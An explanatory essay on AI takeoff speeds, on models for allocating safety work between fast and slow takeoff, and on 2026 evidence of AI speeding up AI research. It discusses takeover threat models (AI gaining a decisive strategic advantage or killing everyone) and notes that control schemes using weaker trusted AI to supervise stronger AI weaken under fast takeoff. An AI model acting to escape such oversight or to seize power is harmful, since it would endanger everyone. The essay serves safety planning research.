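# Whether AI safety effort should prioritize fast-takeoff or slow-takeoff worlds

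## What do fast and slow takeoff mean?

AI takeoff is the period between the first AI of roughly human ability and AI that far exceeds humans in almost all areas. Forecasts of its length range from weeks to decades, and many people doubt that it will happen at all. Its length matters to AI safety, the field that works to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. A long takeoff would give researchers years to study near-human systems and governments years to react to them, while a short one would force both to rely on what they had already prepared. People and money for this work are scarce, and the field has to commit much of both before anyone knows how long takeoff will last.

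The argument goes back to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected a change spread over decades, like the Industrial Revolution, with each invention making the next one possible. Yudkowsky expected AI to reach superintelligence within a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) gave a new argument for the gradual view, that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the world. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) then debated the question in an online chat, which began with Yudkowsky's objections to Christiano's essay. Their views were closer than the labels suggest, since Christiano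 still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. They disagreed partly because they meant different things by "takeoff".

### Measuring takeoff

The simplest measure of takeoff speed is elapsed time. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from a human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, he called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. He modeled the rate of improvement as the effort going into making the system smarter ("optimization power") divided by how hard the system is to improve ("recalcitrance"). Bostrom thought that effort would climb steeply once the AI itself supplied most of it, so he judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely.

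Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in a post for the Global Priorities Project, kept roughly the same start and finish but used only two categories, fast for takeoffs lasting days, weeks or months and slow for those lasting years or decades. This groups a three-year takeoff with a thirty-year one, which is awkward for planning because a government can do far more in thirty years than in three. In what follows, therefore, a takeoff is fast if it lasts less than about a year, intermediate if it lasts about one to five years, and slow (or gradual) if it lasts longer. An earlier name for the middle case is "semi-hard takeoff". Reducing Suffering's *Predictions AGI takeoff speed vs years worked commercial software* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who in 2014 thought such a takeoff, lasting a few years, was far more likely than one lasting five minutes.

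| Length of takeoff | Term used here | Bostrom's term | Cotton-Barratt and Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to days | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Several months | Fast | Moderate | Fast |
| One to five years | Intermediate | Moderate | Slow |
| Five to ten years | Slow | Moderate | Slow |
| Several decades | Slow | Slow | Slow |

Christiano's definition does not fit in the table because it has no fixed start or finish. It uses world output as a proxy for the other effects powerful AI might have, including military advantage. Takeoff is slow, on this definition, if the world economy completes a doubling within some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. World output now takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means growth of 100%, so even a slow takeoff involves growth far faster than today's.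 Christiano guessed that the gap between very powerful AI and incredibly powerful AI would be a matter of years, so his "slow takeoff" covers much of the intermediate band and does not mean decades of gradual adjustment.

Even so, a takeoff that failed Christiano's test would be historically rare. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* searched estimates of world output, starting well before farming began, for any doubling that came without an earlier one at least a quarter as fast. It found two, and the Industrial Revolution was not one of them. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having previously doubled in 4,000 years or less. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began, though the records for that period are thin.

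The output test has two weaknesses. One is that smooth progress can count as either a slow or a fast takeoff. Christiano gave an example in a comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose that AI workers simply add their output to that of humans, and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of the economy then begins when AI produces as much as humans do, because total output goes from two units to four. In the four years before that, AI output grew from almost nothing to one unit, which with a little human growth is just enough for a doubling, so the takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output instead grows fivefold every year, which is still smooth growth, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces only a third as much as humans. No four-year doubling has come first, so the takeoff counts as fast. By the time of the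 comment, Christiano had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, but nearly all of that was for cases close to this boundary, and he gave outright leaps less than 10%.

The other weakness is that GDP may not capture what people worry about. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Tom Davidson, 2023) points out that AI capabilities could grow explosively while bottlenecks delay the effect on GDP or keep it small. Yudkowsky went further. He argued that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little to output when approval and manufacture take up the rest of the time, and his main expectation was growth of about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. That scenario is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test only if machines' consumption of the solar system counts as economic growth.

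Davidson preferred to measure takeoff by what AI can do. It begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when AI could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this would take three years, with superintelligence following less than a year after AI matched human professionals across the board. Measured from the 20% mark, Davidson's takeoff lasts three or four years. The working definition above starts at human level, which makes the same forecast a fast takeoff, although many readers place Davidson on the gradual side of the debate.

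Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposed measuring takeoff by the speed of progress in physical technology, which depends less on such milestones. The baseline is the average pace of human progress over roughly the last twenty years in fields like batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. If in 2028 AI became able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields, the measure would be how many years of progress at that baseline pace each subsequent calendar year would bring.

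On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research leads to vastly superhuman AI within months. Physical technology hardly advances during those months, but then makes centuries' worth of progress in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI cannot accelerate its own development so sharply until machines also do the physical work behind it, so the acceleration shows earlier in the physical world and is less steep. The world still becomes unrecognizable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who are relaxed about AI catastrophe expect neither, and think automated science will make research modestly faster or just keep it from stagnating.

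Cotra's measure bears directly on the dangers. A six-month lead in AI probably gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to impose its will on everyone else, if it turns into a lead of centuries in weapons, but probably not if it amounts to a year or two of ordinary progress. However, the measure has no cut-off between fast and slow, and nobody can measure it fully until AI has automated a great deal of science, by which time most of the planning is over. Elapsed time is cruder but easier to use for deciding what to do beforehand.

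### Speed, continuity and timelines

Takeoff speed refers to how long takeoff lasts, and continuity refers to whether progress comes smoothly or in jumps. People often use "slow" to mean either long or continuous. In *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, the forum writer Raemon complained that this had wasted a great deal of time and proposed "smooth" and "sharp" for continuity instead. A smooth takeoff can be very short. One commenter on the post imagined that developers reach superintelligence just by training with more computing power, and that the first AI able to transform the world takes 3 × 10³³ operations to train while superintelligence takes 10³⁴. Developers might cover that roughly threefold increase in a year without a single jump. A takeoff with sudden advances could also last decades if long plateaus separated them.

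Smooth progress can also feel sudden to the people living through it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some improvement on a benchmark, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely.

Timelines concern how long it will be until AI reaches some milestone, whereas takeoff speed concerns how fast AI advances afterwards. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts only the period up to AI that can automate coding or AI research, and leaves the period from there to superintelligence to other models. In principle, any combination of timeline and takeoff speed is possible. Someone may expect a takeoff that begins next week and lasts days, or one that begins in 2150 and lasts fifty years. People easily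 confuse the two in conversation because "slow takeoff" sounds like "a long time from now", and because, as another of Raemon's commenters noted, some people use the term for a takeoff of more than ten years and others for one of more than six months.

Several forecasters think that short timelines and fast takeoff tend to go together. Davidson gave two reasons, both starting from the possibility that human-level AI is easier to build than people assume. If the total computing power required is modest, the gap between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them cannot be very large. Developers would also cross that gap quickly, because they would start with a small share of the world's chips and could raise their spending many times over. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) reports a similar link. In 17% of all its simulations, research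 speeds up so sharply after full automation that each doubling of AI's contribution takes less than about 70% as long as the one before. The share rises to 35% among simulations in which AI masters coding by 2027. Part of this link is assumed, because the forecasters specified in advance that skill at coding and skill at choosing research directions would tend to improve together.

Other considerations point the opposite way. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind that model, doubted its result because a long wait lets chips pile up. Whatever method finally crosses the threshold could then use an enormous stock of computing power, and takeoff could be extremely fast. Sam Altman used the same reasoning in *Planning for AGI and beyond* to defend moving early. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination, partly because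 there would be less unused computing power. *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* adds that useful early systems attract money and speed up research, so for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a gradual approach gets there sooner. Commenters objected that this fails if investment is already so high that more would not help.

These arguments conflict less than they appear to, and they can all be true at once. Davidson compared worlds in which human-level AI is easy to build with worlds in which it is hard. The argument about early systems holds the difficulty fixed and compares two routes to the same goal, while Kokotajlo worries about how much hardware will exist when human-level AI arrives. There is little evidence about which effect is largest. Short timelines are therefore some reason to take fast takeoff more seriously, but they do not establish how long takeoff will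 last.

### What planning for a takeoff speed involves

The best use of researchers' time, policy work, donors' money and the careers of people who have yet to choose one depends on the speed of takeoff. In a fast takeoff there may be little warning, so the technical methods for controlling a powerful AI have to be ready in advance, and a single developer may decide how to apply them. A slower takeoff leaves time to test methods on systems slightly below human level and to involve governments. It also involves many more companies and states, none of which controls the outcome, so influence over policy matters more.

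Planning for a fast-takeoff world means doing the work that would help most if takeoff turned out to be fast. It does not require believing that takeoff will be fast. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, for instance, thought it reasonable to "condition on" a fast takeoff when choosing technical research, however likely or unlikely it was. They did not think this reasonable when setting overall strategy, because strategy may change the speed of takeoff.

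The most likely world is not necessarily the best one to plan for, because extra work may accomplish more in a less likely one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 70% chance of a slow takeoff and a 30% chance of a fast one. In the slow case, thousands of others will eventually join in, and one more project today raises the chance of a good outcome by 1 in 100,000. In the fast case, hardly anyone else has time to help, and a project aimed at that case raises the chance by 4 in 100,000. Weighted by probability, the slow-takeoff project is worth 0.7 in 100,000 and the fast-takeoff project 1.2, so the fast-takeoff project is the better choice even though a fast takeoff is less likely. But if a fast takeoff is so close to hopeless that the project aimed at it adds only 1 in 100,000 in that case, its value drops to 0.3, and the slow-takeoff project is worth more than twice as much.

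## How can safety work for different takeoff speeds be compared?

That example used made-up figures for how much each project raised the chance of a good outcome. For a real project, that figure is the hardest part of the comparison. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to estimate it without knowing how hard the problem is. The report compared roughly human-level AI arriving soon (within 20 years, so by 2035) with its arriving later (in the 50 years after that), rather than fast takeoff with slow.

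In 2015 almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to arrive late than early. But each extra researcher might matter far more if it arrives early, because only people already around can work on early AI, while people born decades from now can still work on late AI.

### The value of one more unit of work

Cotton-Barratt's starting point was a simple product:

value of an extra unit of work = probability of the scenario × chance that the unit solves the problem

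This is the same calculation as in the earlier example, with a unit such as a year of one researcher's time in place of a whole project.

Nobody can look up the second factor, so Cotton-Barratt reasoned from ignorance in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Suppose that a certain amount of work solves a problem, that anything less achieves nothing, and that nobody knows the amount even to the nearest factor of ten. A sensible guess is then that the amount is about as likely to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years as between 10,000 and 100,000.

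Suppose a problem needs between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years of work, with equal chances for each factor of ten. Going from 100 to 1,000 gives a one-in-three chance of success. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds another third but takes ten times as much work. Each doubling within the range adds about 10 percentage points, so the returns are logarithmic. In general, if x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance of success after z units of work is log(z/x) / log(y/x), and one more unit adds 1 / (z × ln(y/x)). One more researcher-year adds about 0.014 percentage points at a total of 1,000, and a tenth of that at 10,000.

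The total here includes future work done before the solution has to be ready, so neglectedness matters a lot in the comparison. The range of plausible difficulties matters less, since widening it from three factors of ten to six only halves the value of an extra unit of work.

The difficulty of making AI safe still seems to be unknown. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, used a scale on which it might be about as hard as building the steam engine or as hard as the Apollo program, and argued that there is little evidence to rule out Apollo. A forum post, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), estimates that steam-engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, while Apollo and the rocketry that led up to it took more than 3 million, over a hundred times as many. It estimates that 3,600 to 27,000 person-years have gone into AI safety so far. Chatbots produced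 most of these estimates, so they are only illustrations.

There is also some evidence that whole fields of research have logarithmic returns. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt cited Nicholas Rescher's 1978 observation that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a steady rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially. Approvals of new drugs in the US have followed a similar pattern, though perhaps partly for other reasons. However, Roland Wagner-Döbler found this relationship only in mature fields. In young fields, which arguably still include AI safety, the number of first-rate contributors grew more like the square root of the total number of contributors. With square-root returns, ten times as much work on a problem makes an extra unit of work about a third as valuable, compared with a tenth under logarithmic returns.

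And sometimes people know too much about a problem to claim ignorance. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gave the example of Covid vaccines. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay to vaccinate billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference. Returns like these are S-shaped and would favor scenarios that get a moderate amount of work.

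### The relevance discount

Work done long before a problem arrives may address the wrong problem. The philosopher Toby Ord called this nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer might later learn that the main danger lay elsewhere, that regulation would have helped more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

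The discount is smaller for things that can serve many purposes. Money, political influence and committed supporters can be directed to whatever turns out to matter, and Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on growth and on choosing the right direction, with more specific research to follow. A later postscript gives another reason to do some specific research early, credited to Cotton-Barratt: the danger could arrive sooner than expected.

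Putting the pieces together, the chance that a unit of work today solves the problem is proportional to its relevance divided by the total work the problem will receive. Dividing the early case by the late one gives:

value of early work / value of late work = (probability of early AI / probability of late AI) × (relevance of early work / relevance of late work) × (total work on late AI / total work on early AI)

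The last fraction is inverted because the more work is done on late AI, the less valuable an extra unit of that work becomes. The unknown difficulty cancels out if it is about equally uncertain in the two cases.

### What the 2015 estimates implied

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute for their estimates. Eight estimated the probabilities after a discussion. The other inputs each have five estimates, made without discussion.

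| Input | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early relative to late | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of current work, early relative to late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, late relative to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, late relative to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The median probability ratio of 0.22 means about an 18% chance of early AI and an 82% chance of late AI, assuming one of them happens. Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Extra work on early AI was therefore worth about three times as much as extra work on late AI, although early AI was much less likely.

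This calculation assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which the field grows exponentially and new work attracts more work. If someone raises the total done so far by 1%, the total stays 1% higher than it would have been for as long as the growth lasts. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same whenever the deadline falls, so early AI loses the advantage of having fewer people to work on it. The amount of work each problem has already had matters instead, because one unit of work is a larger percentage of a smaller total. The value of work on early AI relative to late AI is then 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable.

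Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. The growth model probably favors late AI too much, since it requires exponential growth to continue for decades.

Neither result is robust. The first model's result ranges from 0.12 with the lowest estimate for every input to 153 with the highest. The medians also depend on the assumption of logarithmic returns, which Cotton-Barratt warned was doing "quite a bit of work". Under square-root returns, the factor of 10 shrinks to about 3.2 and the result falls from 3.3 to 1.0, a tie.

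Because explicit models are fragile, Cotton-Barratt also asked whether people would naturally do too much or too little about early AI. They might do too much because they like problems that are close and concrete. But they might do too little because few people want to spend 20 years preparing for an event with a 1% chance, when they will almost certainly seem to have wasted the time. Cotton-Barratt thought the second effect was probably stronger, which agreed with the models' tentative conclusion that early AI deserved more attention.

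The probabilities have since changed a lot. METR's 2026 forecast puts the near-complete automation of AI research at about 2032, within the period that counted as "soon". If early and late AI were equally likely and nothing else had changed, the first model would give 15 and the second 3, and both would favor early AI. Other inputs have surely changed too, including the amount of work already done.

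### Applying the formula to takeoff speed

A reader commenting on the announcement, *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked whether the analysis assumed a "hard takeoff", an older name for a very fast one. The formula does not require any particular takeoff speed. Its full version covers any two risks, so it can compare fast and slow takeoff instead of early and late AI. Cotton-Barratt did not make this comparison, and the numbers used for it here are invented.

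Comparing takeoff speeds instead of early and late AI changes what two of the inputs mean. More safety work gets done before late AI than before early AI, mainly because there are decades more to do it. But a fast-takeoff world and a slow-takeoff world might reach human-level AI at the same time, after the same amount of safety research. Their total safety work would then differ only by what was done during takeoff.

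Relevance is also harder to judge when comparing takeoff speeds. People have a better idea of what will help with early AI because it is closer in time. As examples of work aimed at early AI, Cotton-Barratt suggested studying the most plausible designs, developing ways to contain an AI, and collecting good data on human values. A fast takeoff need not start sooner than a slow one, so it doesn't have this advantage. People also disagree about which of the two today's research fits better.

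Suppose, as in the earlier example, that takeoff is either fast (30% likely) or slow (70% likely). Suppose also that researchers complete 20,000 useful researcher-years of safety work before AI reaches human level. A fast takeoff leaves time for another 5,000, and a slow one for another 80,000. In both cases, 30% of today's work stays relevant.

| Input | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Factor in the formula | Slow-takeoff work becomes more valuable if |
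|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 70% | 0.43 | a fast takeoff is less than 20% likely |
| Relevance of today's work | 30% | 30% | 1 | relevance to a fast takeoff is below 17.5% |
| Total useful researcher-years | 25,000 | 100,000 | 4 | the fast-takeoff total is above about 43,000 |

The product is 1.7, so an extra unit of work aimed at fast takeoff is worth 1.7 times as much as one aimed at slow takeoff. A large enough change in any input would reverse this, but the totals are the most uncertain inputs because AI systems may do much of the research during takeoff. If they produced 60,000 useful researcher-years in the few months of a fast takeoff, the total for that case would be 80,000 and the product would fall to 0.54. If AI labor also raised the slow-takeoff total to a million, the product would rise to 5.4. If people could not check the AI systems' work in time to use it, the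 fast-takeoff total would stay near 25,000.

If the fast-takeoff total is uncertain, one has to work out the comparison for each possible total and average the results, because extra work is so valuable when the total is small. Suppose that a fast takeoff is equally likely to add 1,000 or 60,000 useful researcher-years, while the slow-takeoff total stays at 100,000. Using the average total for the fast case gives 0.85, which favors slow takeoff. Working out the two possibilities separately gives 2.0 and 0.54, and their average of 1.3 favors fast takeoff. Cotton-Barratt made the same point in general terms, showing that one should average the reciprocal of the total rather than take the reciprocal of the average total.

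The growth model gives a different result. If past work had been split equally between the two cases, only the probabilities would matter, and the answer would be 0.43. On these numbers, someone recruiting new researchers should think more about slow takeoff than someone doing research directly should.

Both calculations assume that the amount of work in each case is enough to make success possible but not certain. This is doubtful for a fast takeoff. If surviving one required at least 200,000 researcher-years of preparation, adding one more researcher-year to 25,000 would achieve nothing, however neglected the problem was. People who consider a fast takeoff nearly hopeless in effect reject this assumption.

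### The value of the future that safety work protects

Cotton-Barratt's formula gives the same value to averting a catastrophe in every scenario. But a future without an AI takeover can still go badly, for example if a handful of people seize power, and this may be more likely in some scenarios than in others. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, adds the missing term:

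value of work against takeover = probability of the scenario × reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

Everything after the probability is the scenario's leverage.

Two of the note's contributors estimated the last term for different dates at which AI might fully automate AI research. Each multiplied the chances of avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people, avoiding other global catastrophes, having enough people with good enough values in power, and avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining between value systems. One got 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other got 0.044 and 0.068. The first contributor's figures are about four to five times the second's, but only the ratio between dates affects the comparison, and the two ratios are similar. The future is worth about 1.3 times as much with the later date on the first contributor's figures, and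 1.5 times as much on the second's. Both contributors gave lower estimates for 2045 than for 2035, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

These figures compare dates, and takeoff speed accounts for only part of the difference. Forethought expects later takeoffs to be slower, which would give institutions more warning. One contributor estimated the risk of a coup in the US, if the US dominates, at 22% for 2027 and 10% for 2035. If a slower takeoff accounted for that whole difference, it would raise the value of the future by about 15%. That would lower the 1.7 in the example to 1.5, and even the larger of the two full ratios would lower it only to 1.1. The contributors had little confidence in the numbers, and said that the same exercise on another day could easily have ranked 2027 first.

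For work that does not target AI takeover, such as preventing coups, the extra term is the chance that humans keep control. Forethought expects that chance to be lower in a fast takeoff, because the most promising safeguards use weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones, which works less well when capabilities rise quickly. If humans keep control in 40% of fast takeoffs and 80% of slow ones, work on preventing coups loses half its relative value in the fast case, and the example's 1.7 falls to 0.86. The same beliefs about the future can therefore favor fast takeoff for technical safety research and slow takeoff for political work.

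### Using the comparison

The formula is most useful against arguments that rest on a single factor. For example, neglectedness alone does not justify prioritizing fast takeoff, because today's research may not apply well to it. When two people disagree about priorities, they can each estimate the inputs and see which one they disagree about.

But people still have to estimate the inputs, and in 2015 five researchers at the same institute differed by a factor of about 20 on how much more total work late AI would get. The formula also takes the probability of each scenario as given, so it cannot be used to assess work that would make a fast takeoff less likely. And it gives the value of only the next unit of work. Each person who moves to fast-takeoff projects adds less than the one before, so an answer of 1.7 is a reason to move some effort, but not all of it.

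Many projects would help at either speed, and their total value is the sum of their value in each case. With the numbers in the table, a project equally useful in both is worth 58% more than one that is just as useful in a fast takeoff but useless in a slow one. Specializing makes sense only if it makes the project at least that much more effective. Cotton-Barratt concluded that work on early and late AI was close enough in value that an unusually good opportunity in one would often beat a typical opportunity in the other. The same is true of takeoff speed with the numbers used here, because the 1.7-fold difference in value between the two cases is probably smaller than the difference between a good project and a mediocre one.

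## How likely is a fast takeoff, on the evidence of late 2026?

Cotton-Barratt's formula needs a probability for each takeoff speed. Most disagreement about those probabilities is about what would happen once AI systems take over AI research. Better AI would do more and better research, which would produce still better AI. If each round of improvement comes faster than the last, AI could go from human level to far beyond it within months, without anyone building more chips. But if each improvement makes the next much harder to find, progress would speed up once and then slow again.

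### A model of the feedback loop

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated what happens after AI becomes able to do all the research at an AI company. They replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900. These systems improve the company's software (its algorithms, data, and techniques for training and running models), while the number of chips, including those used for experiments, stays fixed. In the simulation, three quantities determine how far and how fast AI improves.

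The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves just after full automation than it did from 2020 to 2024. It is far smaller than 900, because testing ideas takes computing power and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. In one survey, five AI researchers guessed that overall progress would become 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of about 5. Davidson and Houlden used a range of 2 to 32 for software alone, with a median of 8.

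Returns to research, written r, are roughly the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research labor. When AI does the research, doubling the software also doubles the labor. If r is above 1, that extra labor more than pays for the next doubling, so progress accelerates. In the model,

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

where p is lower when extra researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for experiments. With p at 0.3, chosen here for illustration, and r at 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. At an r of 0.8, each takes about 5% longer. Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

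The distance to limits is how much more efficient software can become. Davidson and Houlden guessed 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent overall rate, and considered this the most uncertain of the three inputs. In the model, r falls steadily as software approaches the limit.

By one estimate, there is about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. The estimated chances of fitting the same amounts into four months are about 40% and 10%.

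The 60% and 20% estimates are far apart because Davidson and Houlden attribute only half of recent progress to software. Three years of overall progress from software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software improvement. The median initial speed-up of 8 would achieve that within a year, even without further acceleration. Ten years of overall progress requires twenty years' worth of software improvement, so the speed-up would have to rise well above 8 during the year. That requires both good returns to software research and distant limits on software improvement.

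Neither result is exactly the probability of a fast takeoff. Three years of progress separated GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, from OpenAI's o3. Another jump of that size, starting from AI that matches top researchers, would produce AI that is superhuman in many areas but perhaps not in almost all. Six years of progress seems closer to what a fast takeoff would require. Using an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Davidson and Houlden suggested that six years of progress could turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers into 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a human and far more capable than any human expert. Interpolating between their two results on a logarithmic scale gives a little under a 40% chance of six years of progress within one year.

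The simulation leaves out factors that would push this number in both directions. Companies would probably keep adding chips, which would speed up progress, but they might also pause for safety checks or legal review, which would slow it down. Davidson and Houlden called the simulation a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

### What AI companies' data show

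The best evidence about the loop so far comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's internal data between August 12 and October 29, 2026. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not use the unreleased models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

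The public part of the case rests on a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this score 1.9 times as fast as before. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic's models also improved fairly slowly for a period before late 2025, which may make the later speed-up look bigger than it was.

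The cause of the acceleration matters as much for takeoff as its size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors played a large part in late 2025. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A one-time invention like reasoning models can speed up progress without a feedback loop.

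Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. METR thought this undersold the evidence, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The August statement is some reason to doubt that Anthropic was exaggerating in October,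 as one might suspect because it was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. If software and compute used to contribute equally to progress, and compute is growing no faster than before, software has to improve about three times as fast to double the total. Cotra used two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about the total and about AI's share of it. Software progress depends on both labor and experiments. If those matter equally, labor has to grow by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the pace takes increasing amounts of labor. Cotra estimates the increase in labor today at about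 ten times.

Anthropic employees gave a similar figure in informal emoji polls, averaging about 12x. METR considered this very loose evidence.

If Cotra's arithmetic is right, AI that still needs to work with people has already raised the pace of software progress to the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range for full automation, or slightly above it. That makes the lowest values in their range look too low. But at METR's low figure of 1.3, software would be improving only about 1.6 times as fast as before, and the range could stay unchanged.

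The companies' own figures show that much of AI research and development still needs people. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. People were more closely involved in the rest. GovAI also cites OpenAI's September report that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

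### When takeoff starts and how fast it runs

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separated two questions: how soon AI will fully automate AI research, and whether progress will then keep accelerating. Davidson thought METR's findings were strong evidence for full automation coming sooner, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion.

This is because the loop has several steps, and METR's data mostly concern one of them. More capable models now supply much more research labor than Davidson had expected. The data show less about how far extra labor can raise the total research effort when computing power is limited. Progress doubled without faster growth in compute, which counts against the extreme view that labor barely helps on its own. But compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson only slightly raised the estimate of how much capability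 each unit of effort produces, and overall thought either outcome was still possible.

Most of the forecasts that followed combine the two questions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published theirs on November 10 for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. They used two milestones:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.
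- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

A week later Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen, gave a forecast in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He described AI much better than humans at almost everything, which humans would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Patel summarized this as superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, then compared their views in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded to the AI Futures Project in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

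| Forecaster | Event | Probability | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | SAR during 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | "Likely" | Start |
| Mowshowitz | SAR during 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | Start |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI before 2028 | 35–65% | Start and speed |
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year, if development does not slow | About 1 in 3 | Start and speed |
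| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert | Over 50% | Start and speed |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% | Start and speed |
| Davidson and Houlden | More than three years of progress in the year after full automation | About 60% | Speed |

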